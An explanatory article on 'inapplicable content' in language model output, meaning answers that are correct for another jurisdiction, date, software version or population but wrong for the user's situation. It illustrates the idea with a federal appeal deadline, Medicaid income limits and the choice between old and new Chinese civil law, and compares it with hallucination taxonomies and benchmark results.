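# Plausible but Inapplicable Content in Language Model Output

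## What does it mean for an answer to be true but inapplicable?

A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write text, including answers, summaries, contracts and computer code. Some of its mistakes are statements that are correct for a real place, date, product version or group of people but wrong for the person asking, whose situation is different. Examples include a repealed statute quoted as current law and a clinical guideline from another country.

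Suppose someone loses a civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs in US federal court, with judgment entered on May 1, 2026, and asks a chatbot whether they have 30 days to file a notice of appeal. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) use this question in *Position* to illustrate a proposal for grading legal answers by whether the cited law supports the claim. A plausible but wrong answer is yes, citing Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A). That rule exists, covers the time for appealing a civil judgment, and sets a 30-day period.

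The exception comes one paragraph later in *Rule 4. Appeal as of Right* (2026), the copy of the rule from the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Any party may file within 60 days if one of the parties is the United States, a US agency or, in most cases arising from their work, a US officer or employee. The Department of Veterans Affairs is a federal agency, so the user has until June 30. Someone who reads the 30-day answer in mid-June and trusts it will conclude that the right to appeal has lapsed when two weeks remain.

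Now change one fact. If the user had lost to a private company, the same answer with the same citation would be right, and Taranukhin and Shwartz include that version as a matched question. In that case 60 days would be the dangerous answer, because the user would file a month late. A convicted defendant in a federal criminal case has a different period again, 14 days. All three are real. The findings in Congress' *Appeal Time Clarification Act of 2011* (2011) describe 30 days as the time to appeal for most civil actions, which makes it the natural guess for anyone who doesn't check who the parties are. (Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote the sample answers by hand, so the case illustrates the error and is no evidence of how often models make it.)

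### The definition

The governing context is the set of facts that determine which rule, guideline, clause or software interface is correct. The real alternatives are called variants. A claim *c* is inapplicable in context *k* if it is wrong in *k* but correct in some other context *k′*, and output that makes such a claim is inapplicable content. For example, *c* could be "you have 30 days to appeal", *k* a civil case with a federal agency as a party, and *k′* a civil case between private parties.

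Whether an answer is true depends on which sentence counts as the claim. "Rule 4(a)(1)(A) sets a 30-day period" is true regardless of the parties, and a good answer to the veteran's question could well include it. The mistake is inferring "you have 30 days" from it. Contract clauses and lines of code are neither true nor false, so "correct" has to mean that the clause has its intended legal effect in that kind of document, or that the code runs as intended on that release.

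Feng (2026) formalizes this idea in *GT-FENG*, a framework for scoring answers about rules. *G(q, j, t, d)* is the value a rule sets for quantity *q* in jurisdiction *j* at time *t* under legal definition *d*. An answer is correct if it equals the value of *G* for the quantity, jurisdiction, time and definition that the question is about. It is inapplicable when it differs from that value but equals the value of *G* for the same quantity in some other documented jurisdiction, at another time or under another definition. An income limit for the wrong state can therefore be inapplicable, but giving the limit for infants when the user wanted the one for pregnant women is a different mistake, because it changes the quantity *q*.

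The other context, *k′*, must be actual and documented, such as a jurisdiction with the rule on its books, a published guideline, or a released version of the software. Otherwise, almost any falsehood would count as true but inapplicable. If the chatbot had answered "37 days", for example, one could imagine a court system where that answer would be correct. Output that is correct in no actual, documented context, such as an invented court case, is fabrication.

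The condition makes the definition checkable, but how much it excludes depends on the question. In *Right Number, Wrong State?*, Feng (2026) asked two models for income limits in Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people on low incomes, in all 50 states and the District of Columbia. Those 51 jurisdictions share only 30 to 36 distinct values for each limit, so a wrong number will often match another state's value by coincidence. One model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, gave 41% of the federal poverty level as Oklahoma's July 2025 limit for parents. This was wrong, but it was Iowa's current limit and had been Oklahoma's in 2018. The answer is inapplicable whether it is treated as Iowa's limit or as Oklahoma's old one, but the number alone doesn't show whether the model had the wrong state, had the wrong year, or guessed.

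The condition excludes hardly anything when the question is yes/no. In *GT-FENG*, Feng rephrased the Medicaid questions to ask whether a state's limit is above some threshold. The models gave 910 wrong answers that stayed the same on a second try, and every one matched more than one documented source (about 47 to 51 on average, depending on the model). "Inapplicable" is therefore informative mainly when many answers are possible, as with a specific figure, a named function or the wording of a clause. Even then, calling a claim inapplicable doesn't establish where the model got it.

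### Which facts govern the answer

Researchers studied such answers before chatbots were widely used. *SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021) describes a context as a type plus a value and covers two types, time and place. In one of its examples, the answer to "When was the last time states were created?" is 1959 in the United States and October 1, 1996 in Nigeria. Zhang and Choi estimated that about 16.5% of the questions in NQ-Open, a widely used collection of information-seeking questions, have answers that depend on time or place.

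Time and place are not enough for the professional uses of language models. Five kinds of governing context cover most of the cases:

- Place. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in Feng's Medicaid test, gave 405% of the poverty level as New Mexico's limit for infants. That is New York's limit.
- Date. The "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* governed constitutional challenges to US abortion restrictions until the Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in 2022. An answer that applies the test to a challenge in 2026 describes a real former standard.
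- Version. The Python data library pandas had a method for appending rows to a table, `DataFrame.append`, which release 2.0 removed. Code that calls it works on release 1.5 and fails on 2.0.
- The people concerned. Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026), in *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, work through the sale of a holding in an Indian debt fund worth Rs. 552,835. An investor who lives in India receives that sum. For one who lives abroad, tax comes off before the money reaches the bank, and Rs. 536,350 arrives.
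- The stage of a process or the type of document. If the loser of a federal civil case makes a timely motion for a new trial, the time to appeal runs from the order that disposes of the motion, so "count from the judgment" stops being right at that point. Among documents, a clause dividing up a company's past tax bills belongs in an agreement to buy the company and has no business in an office lease.

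One category from medicine overlaps several on the list. *One Patient, Many Contexts* (Li, Reis and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "contextual errors" for outputs that look appropriate given the medical record but are flawed because context is missing or misunderstood. That context includes the clinical specialty, the patient population, the region and the hospital's resources. The term is broader than inapplicable content because it also covers advice that would suit no patient anywhere.

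The kinds combine and can always be divided more finely. Yadav and colleagues count fourteen dimensions for financial questions alone, but they sensibly treat a dimension as material only when changing it moves the answer by more than the tolerance to which it is reported. The same test works outside finance. The deadline is 60 days for both the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Department of Agriculture, but 30 days for a furniture company, so the governing context includes only whether the organization is an agency or a company.

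### How a context reaches a model

Whether a model's output reflects any of these facts depends on how developers build the model and what the user gives it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, has standard definitions of the main terms.

Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage. Over weeks or months, developers run huge amounts of text through the model and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until it captures the patterns in that text. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. The weights store what the model has learned, so if a legislature later amends a statute, they won't reflect the change unless the developer trains the model further.

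Everything else has to come in through the prompt, the input the model processes to generate its output. A prompt usually holds more than the user's question. The company running a chatbot may put standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the question. Many products also use retrieval, in which software searches the web or a document collection and adds the results to the prompt before the model answers. Those results can include the current rule or, just as easily, the neighboring state's rule. An agent is a model that can also call tools, such as one that looks up the customer's profile.

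Benchmarks, which are standardized tests that score models on a fixed set of tasks, have often left this subject out. Zhang and Choi found that people compiling earlier question sets often rejected questions whose answers depend on location, because they couldn't agree which location to assume.

### Stated, inferable or missing

An answer can meet the definition whether or not the model is at fault. One question from Yadav and colleagues is "What are the returns of HDFC Flexi Cap Fund?" Over the same three years, investors in the fund's Direct plan earned 14.72% a year, while investors in its Regular plan, which has the same portfolio but different fees, earned 13.97%. A model that replies only "14.72%" gives the right figure to a Direct investor but not to a Regular one, although it did the same thing both times. Judging the model as well as the answer requires knowing whether the deciding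 fact, here the customer's plan, was in the prompt, whether the model could have obtained it, or whether it was unavailable.

In the appeal example, the question names the department, so the user stated the context and the model ignored it. Feng's Medicaid questions are the same kind of case, because each one names the state and the month. But "ignored" is not always the right word, because a model with no reliable record of New Mexico's limit cannot produce it, however much weight it puts on the words "New Mexico". The output alone doesn't show whether the model lacked the right variant or had it and didn't use it, so telling the two apart takes an extra test. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026), a study of old and new Chinese civil law, includes such a test, in which the model receives the text of a provision and has to pick which of two versions of the statute it comes from.

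Sometimes nobody states the context, but the model could have inferred it or looked it up. For example, a question that mentions HMRC, the British tax authority, is about British tax. In one run that Yadav and colleagues report, an agent never called an available profile tool that recorded the investor's residence abroad. They had picked that model because it failed in earlier trials, so the run illustrates how the failure happens but can't be used to estimate how often.

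Inference can also go wrong, most obviously when a model infers the user's country from their language. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short prompts on subjects like unemployment insurance, in English and in Chinese, without naming a country. When the system prompt required a single answer, 74.5% of the responses to English prompts assumed US rules and 53.3% of the responses to Chinese prompts assumed China's. These are default variants, the ones a model gives when nothing in the prompt points to another. The requirement for one answer accounted for much of this, since without a system prompt about seven in ten responses to the English prompts compared several countries or stayed general. For a Chinese speaker living in Germany, neither default is useful, and language is a poor guide to where they pay taxes.

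In the remaining cases, the context is missing and the model should have asked for it. Taranukhin and Shwartz give the example of a tenant who asks how many days they have to file a claim against a landlord who won't repair the heating. The deadline depends on the tenant's location, which the tenant never mentioned, so no number of days is a safe answer. Models seem to be better at noticing such gaps than at acting on them. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that models often identify a question as ambiguous when told to judge whether it is, but overwhelmingly answer it directly when it is asked as an ordinary question. Models asked clarifying questions even less often when retrieved documents were added.

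Researchers differ on when a model should ask the user for more information. Yadav and colleagues would have it use what is known about the investor, or otherwise state the basis of its answer and name the alternatives. It should ask only when there is no basis at all. Wang and Suresh would have the system ask for the location first, though they accept that constant questions burden newcomers who may not know the local terms. Much of the disagreement probably stems from how many possible answers there are. Two fund plans fit into one sentence, so listing both doesn't burden the reader. The tenant's deadline, however, could differ in every state and country, and may also depend on the lease and the date of notice. Taranukhin and Shwartz's example of a good answer for this case offers to explain the usual steps of a repair request, and asks for the location and the date of notice before giving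 any deadline.

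## How does inapplicable content differ from other errors called hallucination?

Hallucination is the common name for false or unsupported output from a language model, and many people would apply it to the veteran's wrong appeal deadline. Researchers define the word in several ways, and the 30-day answer is a hallucination under only some of their definitions. Hardly any of the definitions give this kind of error its own category.

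### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

One widely used pair of terms comes from research on automatic summaries. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, counted any part of a summary that the source document doesn't support as a hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material in the document, and an extrinsic one adds material from outside it. Neither has to be false. One model summarized an article about the London mayoral election and added the year, 2016, which the article never mentioned. The year was right, so Maynez and colleagues called it a "factual hallucination". (This was unusual, as over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations they found were wrong.)

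Under this scheme, the label for the 30-day answer depends on what else is in the prompt. If the prompt includes all of Rule 4, the answer contradicts the rule and is an intrinsic hallucination. If a retrieval system supplied only the paragraph with the 30-day period, the answer agrees with its source and isn't a hallucination, though it is no more useful to the veteran. If the prompt includes no document, there is nothing to compare the answer with.

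*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) adapts the terms to chatbots, which often answer without a document, by treating the training data as the source. Output is then an extrinsic hallucination if it is inconsistent with the training data, but not if some part of the data supports it. In the paper's example, a model whose knowledge stops in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics, although the Paris games have since taken place. The paper classifies this as a failure of factuality rather than a hallucination.

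Under that rule, most inapplicable content doesn't count as hallucination, because training data contains material such as repealed statutes and foreign guidelines. Bang and colleagues draw the line there because measuring factuality requires an outside authority on what is true, which can be hard to agree on. But a model could then regularly quote repealed law and still have a low hallucination rate. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) also separates hallucination from factuality.

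### Factuality and faithfulness

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) sorts errors by what the output conflicts with. Factuality hallucinations conflict with real-world facts or can't be verified against them. Faithfulness hallucinations conflict with the user's instructions, the context the user supplied, or another part of the same output.

Huang and colleagues divide factuality errors into contradictions and fabrications. Under this division, the 30-day answer counts as a contradiction, as does their example of Thomas Edison inventing the telephone, which is true nowhere. One could also call the 30-day answer a faithfulness error, since the user named the department. The survey mentions once-correct answers that are now outdated, but only as a result of old training data, not as a class of error.

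*The Map of Misbelief* (2025) objects that this split confuses where an error comes from with the standard for judging it. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) notes that factuality hallucinations can be intrinsic or extrinsic, so the categories of the two schemes overlap. The objection seems right for inapplicable content. Checking the veteran's answer requires both the prompt and facts about the world, because the prompt determines which real rule to compare the answer with. The split is still in use, for example in the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026).

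### Schemes made for law

*Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of commercial legal research tools, grades responses on correctness and groundedness. A response is incorrect if it contains any false information. The study then grades correct responses as grounded if valid references support the key claims, ungrounded if the key claims have no citation, and misgrounded if the response misinterprets its source or cites an inapplicable one. Incorrect and misgrounded responses both count as hallucinations.

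In ordinary computer-science usage, an answer that faithfully repeats a case from the wrong state is grounded, but the study calls it misgrounded. Inapplicable content still has no label of its own. The study grades an answer "incorrect" if the wrong state's rule makes it wrong, just as it would an invention, and "misgrounded" if the answer happens to be right anyway, just as it would a misread case. It separates inapplicable content only in its list of causes, where "inapplicable authority" covers sources from the wrong jurisdiction or court, the wrong statute, and overruled cases.

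A much finer scheme has the same problem. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) sorts the errors of legal agents into 27 subclasses, using 3,414 questions on Chinese law. Its "Jurisdiction Error" subclass covers choosing the wrong court, such as sending a case to a basic-level court when the sum in dispute is too large. Applying the wrong place's law falls under other subclasses. "Citation–Content Misapplication" covers both real sources that don't apply and sources whose content the agent misdescribes. Confusion about a law's territorial scope is grouped with mistakes about which source outranks which, under "Hierarchy Error".

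Outdated rules can also be classified under other kinds of error. Zhou and colleagues' example of a "Period Error" is an answer that gives the general limitation period as two years instead of three. Two years was the period under China's earlier civil law, so the answer is inapplicable, but it is labeled only as an error about a deadline.

Zhou and colleagues tested 18 combinations of models and agent software, and even the best made at least one error in 89.0% of its runs. On closed-ended questions, 68% of the correct answers came with a legal error somewhere in the agent's work. These rates are high partly by design, because the researchers kept a closed-ended question only if six screening models each failed it on all four attempts. The results also can't give a separate rate for inapplicable content, because the relevant subclasses include other mistakes.

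All of these schemes compare the output with the reference that applies to the case, whether that is a document, the training data, the world or the governing law. This comparison can show that the answer is wrong. Showing that the answer is correct in some other context would also require comparing it with a reference that doesn't apply to the case, which none of the schemes requires.

### Factual and contextual errors in descriptions of people

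Goyal, Nenkova and Daumé (2023), in *Factual or Contextual?*, distinguished two kinds of error in short descriptions of people in news articles. They called a description nonfactual if it suited the article but was false of the person, and incongruous if it was true of the person but out of place. For example, one text quoted a line from William Blake, and the right description was "the English Poet". "The English Painter" is incongruous because Blake was also a painter, but that description doesn't suit a quotation from his writing.

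In the main task, a model saw an article with one description of a person removed and had to write the missing description. Goyal and colleagues measured how much the wording of the model's description overlapped with three texts: the original description, the person's Wikipedia article, and the article's descriptions of other people. They then labeled it according to the closest match. For T5-base, a small model they had trained for the task, 56% of descriptions were labeled accurate, 28% nonfactual and 15% incongruous, averaged over three measures of overlap.

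Goyal and colleagues also had models choose from four ready-made options, and the balance between the two errors reversed. RoBERTa, another small model, picked the incongruous description in 22% of cases and the nonfactual one in 7%. When the options were facts from a database, the figures were 10% and 8%. Models made relatively more incongruous errors about well-known people and relatively more nonfactual errors about obscure ones. The researchers found the latter worrying because readers are least likely to notice a false description of someone they have never heard of.

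Word overlap is a crude measure, but human ratings supported the labels. On a five-point scale, annotators rated the original descriptions 3.71 on average and the incongruous ones 2.28. The models are far smaller than today's, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

The two classes also don't match the distinction between fabrication and inapplicable content. "The English Painter" is true of Blake in any article, so it is closer to irrelevant than to inapplicable. The nonfactual class matches inapplicable content better. In one example, the model described Congressman Darrell Issa as "White House spokesman", which was wrong for Issa but right for Jay Carney, whom the same article mentioned.

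Goyal and colleagues left open whether models with retrieval would make the same two kinds of error. Later classifications mostly didn't use their distinction, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats the two older pairs of terms as the fundamental ones. Feng's Medicaid tests are closer in method because they compare a model's wrong figures with real figures from other states and years.

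### The nearest relations

Four other kinds of error are easy to confuse with inapplicable content:

- Fabrication. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model citing Article 1300 of China's Civil Code, which has only 1,260 articles.
- A real source cited for what it doesn't say. Westlaw's AI research tool claimed that the Supreme Court case *Robers v. United States* treats a lender's receipt of the collateral as a return of part of the loan money. The case is real, but as *Hallucination-Free?* points out, it held the opposite. The description is wrong whatever the user's situation.
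- Correct but irrelevant material. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies that the capital is Paris. This is true for the user too, but it isn't a translation.
- An overbroad rule. Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI wrote that the federal rule on dying declarations, which lets courts hear a dying person's statement about the cause of death, could in theory apply to any kind of case. The rule actually covers only homicide prosecutions and civil cases.

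The last of these can lead to inapplicable content. "Any kind of case" is a false description of the federal rule no matter who asks. But if a model relied on it in a robbery prosecution and concluded that the victim's last words were admissible as a dying declaration, that conclusion would be inapplicable, because it could be correct in a homicide prosecution.

Real answers often contain more than one of these errors. Asked about searches of cars, LexisNexis' tool Lexis+ AI presented the rule from a California case known as *Arturo D.* as good law and cited in support *People v. Lopez*, which overruled *Arturo D.* The rule is inapplicable because it is out of date, and the citation misdescribes *Lopez*. It makes more sense to label the two claims separately than to choose one label for the whole answer. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, likewise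 break an output into individual claims before judging it.

*Hallucination-Free?* also includes a case that is harder to classify. Westlaw's tool described a paragraph of bankruptcy Rule 4007 that makes certain deadlines jurisdictional, which would mean a court could not excuse a late filing. The tool fabricated the paragraph, but the legal claim in it seems to come from a real 1996 court decision. A later Supreme Court ruling probably invalidated that decision, so the claim may also be inapplicable. A reviewer who stops after finding that the paragraph doesn't exist will record only the fabrication.

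### Four tests of whether the class is distinct

A clear definition does not guarantee that a category is useful. Four tests would help show whether inapplicable content deserves separate treatment.

1. Does a different check expose it? Looking up a rule exposes a fabrication, and reading it exposes a misdescribed source. The 30-day answer survives both checks if the reviewer reads only the cited paragraph. Someone also has to compare the rule's scope with the facts of the case. Zhou and colleagues gave their agents separate tools for these jobs: one returns the text of a legal article, and another judges whether the article applies to a set of facts. The difference matters only to a reviewer who doesn't have the right answer, since an answer key catches every kind of error.

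2. Does the model hold the right knowledge? One could ask the model directly how long the parties have to appeal when a federal agency is involved. A model that knows the 60-day rule failed to apply it, while one that doesn't filled a gap in its knowledge with a real rule. Both probably happen, in which case this test divides inapplicable content into two groups and doesn't set the whole class apart.

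3. Does a different repair work? Bang and colleagues use this argument to separate hallucination from factuality. A model that declines to answer when uncertain will hallucinate less but know no more, whereas retrieval can supply missing knowledge. For inapplicable content, the test is whether adding the date, place and parties to the prompt, or filtering retrieved documents by them, reduces it more than it reduces fabrication. Retrieval without such a filter is less promising. *Hallucination-Free?* notes that most retrieval systems select documents by similarity of text, and a repealed rule may have almost the same wording as its replacement.

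4. Do wrong answers cluster on real variants more than chance predicts? The quantity to measure is the wrong-context share, the fraction of a model's wrong answers that would be correct in another actual context. Suppose the states use 35 different income limits, all whole percentages from 100 to 400. A model that picks a wrong percentage at random will hit another state's limit in 34 cases out of 300, or about 11% of the time. A wrong-context share of 60% would then be good evidence that the model draws on real limits, while 15% would be weak evidence. Actual guesses probably favor round numbers, and so do legislatures, so a fair baseline would be higher than 11%.

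Inapplicable content needs a different check almost by definition, so passing that test reveals little about how models work. The category could pass or fail the other three tests. If it failed all three, it would still help reviewers decide what to look for, but developers would have little reason to treat inapplicable content separately from other wrong answers.

### Is every error relative to some context?

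One could object that being wrong in one context and right in another is not a special kind of error. The basis for this objection is Liu and colleagues' argument that every definition of hallucination assumes a "reference world model" and a policy for resolving conflicts between sources. In their account, an output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false according to that reference and policy.

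One paper opens with an example in which a passage says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked for his address replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real one. A researcher who works on summaries might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general questions might not, because the reply is true. If whether something is an error always depends on what it is checked against, "wrong here but right elsewhere" seems to describe every error.

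Every false claim conflicts with the reference that governs the case, but many false claims aren't inapplicable, because they don't match any other actual, documented reference. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, a model names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse. Murakami hadn't won in any earlier year either. If the model had named Annie Ernaux, its answer would have been inapplicable, because she won in 2022.

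The objection still has some force because there are so many actual contexts that almost any plausible deadline has probably been correct in one of them. The comparison with chance guards against this problem only if researchers choose the list of contexts before they look at the model's answers.

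## How often do models apply the wrong law?

When a legislature replaces a statute, the old version governs some disputes and the new version governs others, and courts record which one they applied. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* uses such a change in Chinese civil law to measure how often models choose the wrong version. In cases that courts decided under the old law, the models mostly cited the new one.

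### Old and new civil law in China

China's Civil Code took effect on January 1, 2021 and replaced separate statutes, including the Contract Law, the Property Law and the Marriage Law. Courts still have to use the old statutes in some cases because, under the principle of non-retroactivity, the governing law is generally the one in force when the relevant events happened. The study gives the example of a dispute decided in 2023 about a guarantee from 2016.

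As an exception, the Code can apply to earlier events if it fills a gap in the old law or better protects the parties' rights. It also covers a dispute about a contract made before the Code came into force if the performance in question took place afterward.

The researchers collected 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. They gave models the facts and the plaintiff's claims from a judgment, left out the court's reasoning, and asked which legal provisions should apply. They treated the provisions the court had cited as the correct answer.

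They call this task Temporal Applicable-Law Determination, or TALD. For each provision *i*, *yᵢ* is the version the court applied and *ŷᵢ* is the version the model gave, with −1 meaning that the provision doesn't apply. The score for one case is:

(number of provisions with *ŷᵢ* = *yᵢ* ≠ −1) ÷ (number of provisions with *yᵢ* ≠ −1 or *ŷᵢ* ≠ −1)

The score is the number of provisions on which the model and the court agree, including the version, divided by the number that either of them chose. Suppose a court applied two provisions of the old Contract Law. A model names the first correctly, gives the Civil Code version of the second, and adds a third provision that the court didn't use. It matches one provision out of three, so it scores 0.33. Because partly correct answers also count, an average of 0.25 doesn't mean that a model got a quarter of the cases right.

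The researchers tested nine models in a thinking mode, where the model writes out its reasoning before answering, or at a high-effort setting. Each run used 100 old-law cases and 100 new-law cases, all chosen at random, and the scores are averages over four runs.

| Model | Old-law cases | New-law cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.237 | 0.701 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.148 | 0.730 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.135 | 0.843 |
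| LegalOne-8B | 0.093 | 0.800 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.092 | 0.746 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.080 | 0.787 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.028 | 0.798 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.020 | 0.765 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.014 | 0.820 |

Every model scored above 0.70 on cases governed by new law and below 0.25 on cases governed by old law. The standard errors are all below 0.03, so sampling error can't explain the gap. A high score on new-law cases is also weaker evidence of skill than it seems, because a program that always cited the Civil Code without checking dates could produce the pattern in the bottom row.

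The researchers then sorted the errors into three types. In an "old-to-new" error, the model misses an earlier law that the court applied and cites the Civil Code instead. In a "new-to-old" error, the model cites an earlier law when the court applied the Civil Code. In an "irrelevant-law" error, the model cites no version of the required law. Each missed law counts as a fraction of the laws the case required, so missing one of three adds a third. Old-to-new errors made up 69–94% of each model's weighted errors, and new-to-old errors at most 14%.

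Most of these old-to-new errors are inapplicable content in the strict sense, because the Civil Code is real law that governs other cases. The count is slightly too broad, since it includes answers that cite both versions of a law when the court applied the old one. The imbalance between the two directions is more informative than the high share, because a model that chose between versions by coin flip would make about as many errors in each direction. The high share alone would not prove much, since with only two versions the wrong one is always real law.

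### What the even split does to the numbers

That last comparison works because the researchers built the dataset with equal numbers of old-law and new-law cases, 25,978 of each. They chose this split, so it doesn't show how often old law governs in practice. The old-law share of a court's caseload should shrink in the years after 2021.

A model's overall score depends heavily on the share of cases governed by old law. Gemini 3.1 Pro would average 0.49 if old law governed half the cases, and 0.77 if it governed one in ten. Someone who tested the model on an ordinary sample of recent disputes could easily miss the problem.

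The 69–94% figure also depends on the split. Suppose that, on the even split, 80% of a model's weighted errors are old-to-new, 5% are new-to-old, and 15% are irrelevant-law errors divided equally between old-law and new-law cases. Reducing the share of old-law cases from half to a tenth multiplies the errors on those cases by 0.2 and the errors on new-law cases by 1.8. Old-to-new errors then make up only 40% of the total. The separate scores for old-law and new-law cases don't depend on the split, so they are better to quote.

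### Do the models know the old law?

A model might cite the wrong version because it never learned the right one. The researchers tested this with two sets of multiple-choice questions. The first had 50 questions on telling old provisions from new ones by their text. In one pair, the old Succession Law lets the descendants of a child who died before the deceased inherit in that child's place, while the Code extends this right to the children of a sibling who died before the deceased. The models scored between 0.88 and 1.00, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

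The second set had 16 questions about which law applies under a stated condition, such as when a contract was formed before the Code and performed after it. All nine models scored above 0.80.

The researchers conclude that missing knowledge is unlikely to be the main cause of the failures. The questions alone don't quite establish this. Recognizing a provision on the page is easier than recalling it from a description of a dispute, so a model could answer them correctly and still be unable to produce the old provision.

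The hints provide better evidence. The weak hint was an instruction to consider the timing of events, the law's temporal effect, and retroactivity. It contained no rule for choosing between versions of the law and no information about the case. The strong hint added a short summary of non-retroactivity and its exceptions.

On old-law cases, the weak hint raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 0.131 to 0.503 at medium effort, and GPT-5.4's from 0.196 to 0.472. Since the hint supplied no provisions, these models must already have been able to produce much of the old law. The evidence is weaker for Claude Opus 4.6, which rose only from 0.014 to 0.113 at its highest effort setting, and to 0.156 with the strong hint. It may have lacked the old provisions, or the hints may have failed to change its tendency to apply newer law.

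The researchers tested the hints only on old-law cases. A reminder about retroactivity could make a model favor old law in general, in which case some of the gain on those cases would come with more errors on new-law cases.

Without hints, general reasoning ability barely predicted a model's old-law score. The rank correlations between old-law scores and published benchmark results were 0.15 for GPQA (graduate-level science), 0.16 for Humanity's Last Exam (expert academic questions) and 0.19 for LiveCodeBench (programming), where 1 would mean that the two rankings agree perfectly. With the strong hint, they rose to 0.46, 0.58 and 0.76. These figures are rough because they come from only 10 to 13 combinations of model and setting, but they fit the idea that strong models have an ability they don't use by default.

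More thinking didn't reliably help either. GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.021 with no reasoning to 0.237 at high effort, but Claude Opus 4.6 stayed between 0.014 and 0.026 at every setting. The best score without a hint, 0.292, came from the non-thinking version of Qwen3-30B, while the thinking version scored 0.020. With the strong hint, the thinking version scored higher, at 0.395 compared with 0.164.

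The researchers also measured how uncertain four open-weight models were about the next word at points where their reasoning mentioned a law or its period of validity. Both hints increased this uncertainty, as well as accuracy, in all four models. This is consistent with the models normally settling on the new law too early, but it doesn't show that they weighed the old law as an alternative, since uncertainty about a word can have other sources.

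### Newer models

An October 2026 revision of the study also tests the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families, without hints. Every configuration still did worse on old-law cases, but some did considerably better on them than earlier models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 0.279 and 0.323, depending on effort, compared with 0.014 for Opus 4.6 in the main test. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best old-law score, 0.410, at medium effort. The same model scored 0.329 at maximum effort.

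Part of the improvement looks like a shift toward applying old law rather than better judgment about which law applies. With no reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.124 on old-law cases and 0.788 on new-law cases. At medium effort, it scored 0.410 and 0.682. Whether the average improves depends on the mix of cases. It rises from 0.46 to 0.55 on an even split, but would drop from 0.72 to 0.65 if only one case in ten fell under old law.

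The researchers acknowledge that results from Chinese civil judgments may not carry over to other legal systems, and that they studied only the choice between versions of a law from different times. Whether models have a similar default when choosing between jurisdictions remains open. The study also treats the court's own citations as the right answer. Two legally trained members of the team checked about 1% of the judgments, but only to see whether the software had extracted the text correctly, not whether the court had chosen the right version.

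### Is the bias always toward new law?

The Civil Code had been in force for years before any of these models came out, so their training data probably contained plenty of it. If an amendment passed after a model's training ended, the training data would contain only the old rule. These results therefore don't show that models generally apply new law over old.

Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, tested for both errors in German law. Some of their 312 questions concern amendments made after a model's training, where the model may apply the superseded rule. Others concern facts governed by an earlier version of the law, where it may apply the newer one. They ran the questions on five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, with and without access to outside sources, and concluded that a reliable system has to treat a law's validity at the relevant date as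 a hard constraint. Simply telling a model to prefer the latest version would fix its answers about amendments but worsen its answers about earlier facts.

Two other benchmarks also test how models handle dates. One of them, *LexKairos* (2026), tests four skills separately: stating when a version of a statute took effect, naming the version in force on a given date, following the timing of a case, and matching statute to case. The separate results can show whether a model fails at remembering dates or at using them.

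*NitiBench+* (2026) covers Thai law, with 1,670 items from three courts and a public ranking of 33 models. It links every correct citation to the version of the law in force on the date of the court's decision and pairs that version with the current text. Much as in the Chinese comparison, a general index of model intelligence separated strong models from weak ones but didn't predict the order among the best.

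The law in force on the date of the decision doesn't always govern the case, though that date is convenient to use. In the Chinese example, a 2023 decision could depend on the law of 2016. A benchmark that used the version in force in 2023 would then mark the right answer wrong, unless it included a correction for such cases.

### Commercial research tools in 2024

The Chinese study tested models without a legal database. Lawyers often use products that search one before answering, which should help with changes in the law. *Hallucination-Free?* tested three of these products (Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI) and, for comparison, GPT-4 without a database. The researchers published their plan and questions in advance and ran the tests between March and May 2024.

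Of the 202 questions, 80 were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation, and 70 concerned differences between jurisdictions or law that had recently changed. Another 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as the author of an opinion. The researchers graded every answer by hand. Another grader independently scored 48 of the answers, and the two sets of labels agreed 85.4% of the time.

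Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's tool on about 33%. All three did better than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately. Ask Practical Law AI answered only 19% accurately, mainly because 62% of its answers were incomplete. Hallucinations were slightly more common on the questions about place and time, but were common on general questions too.

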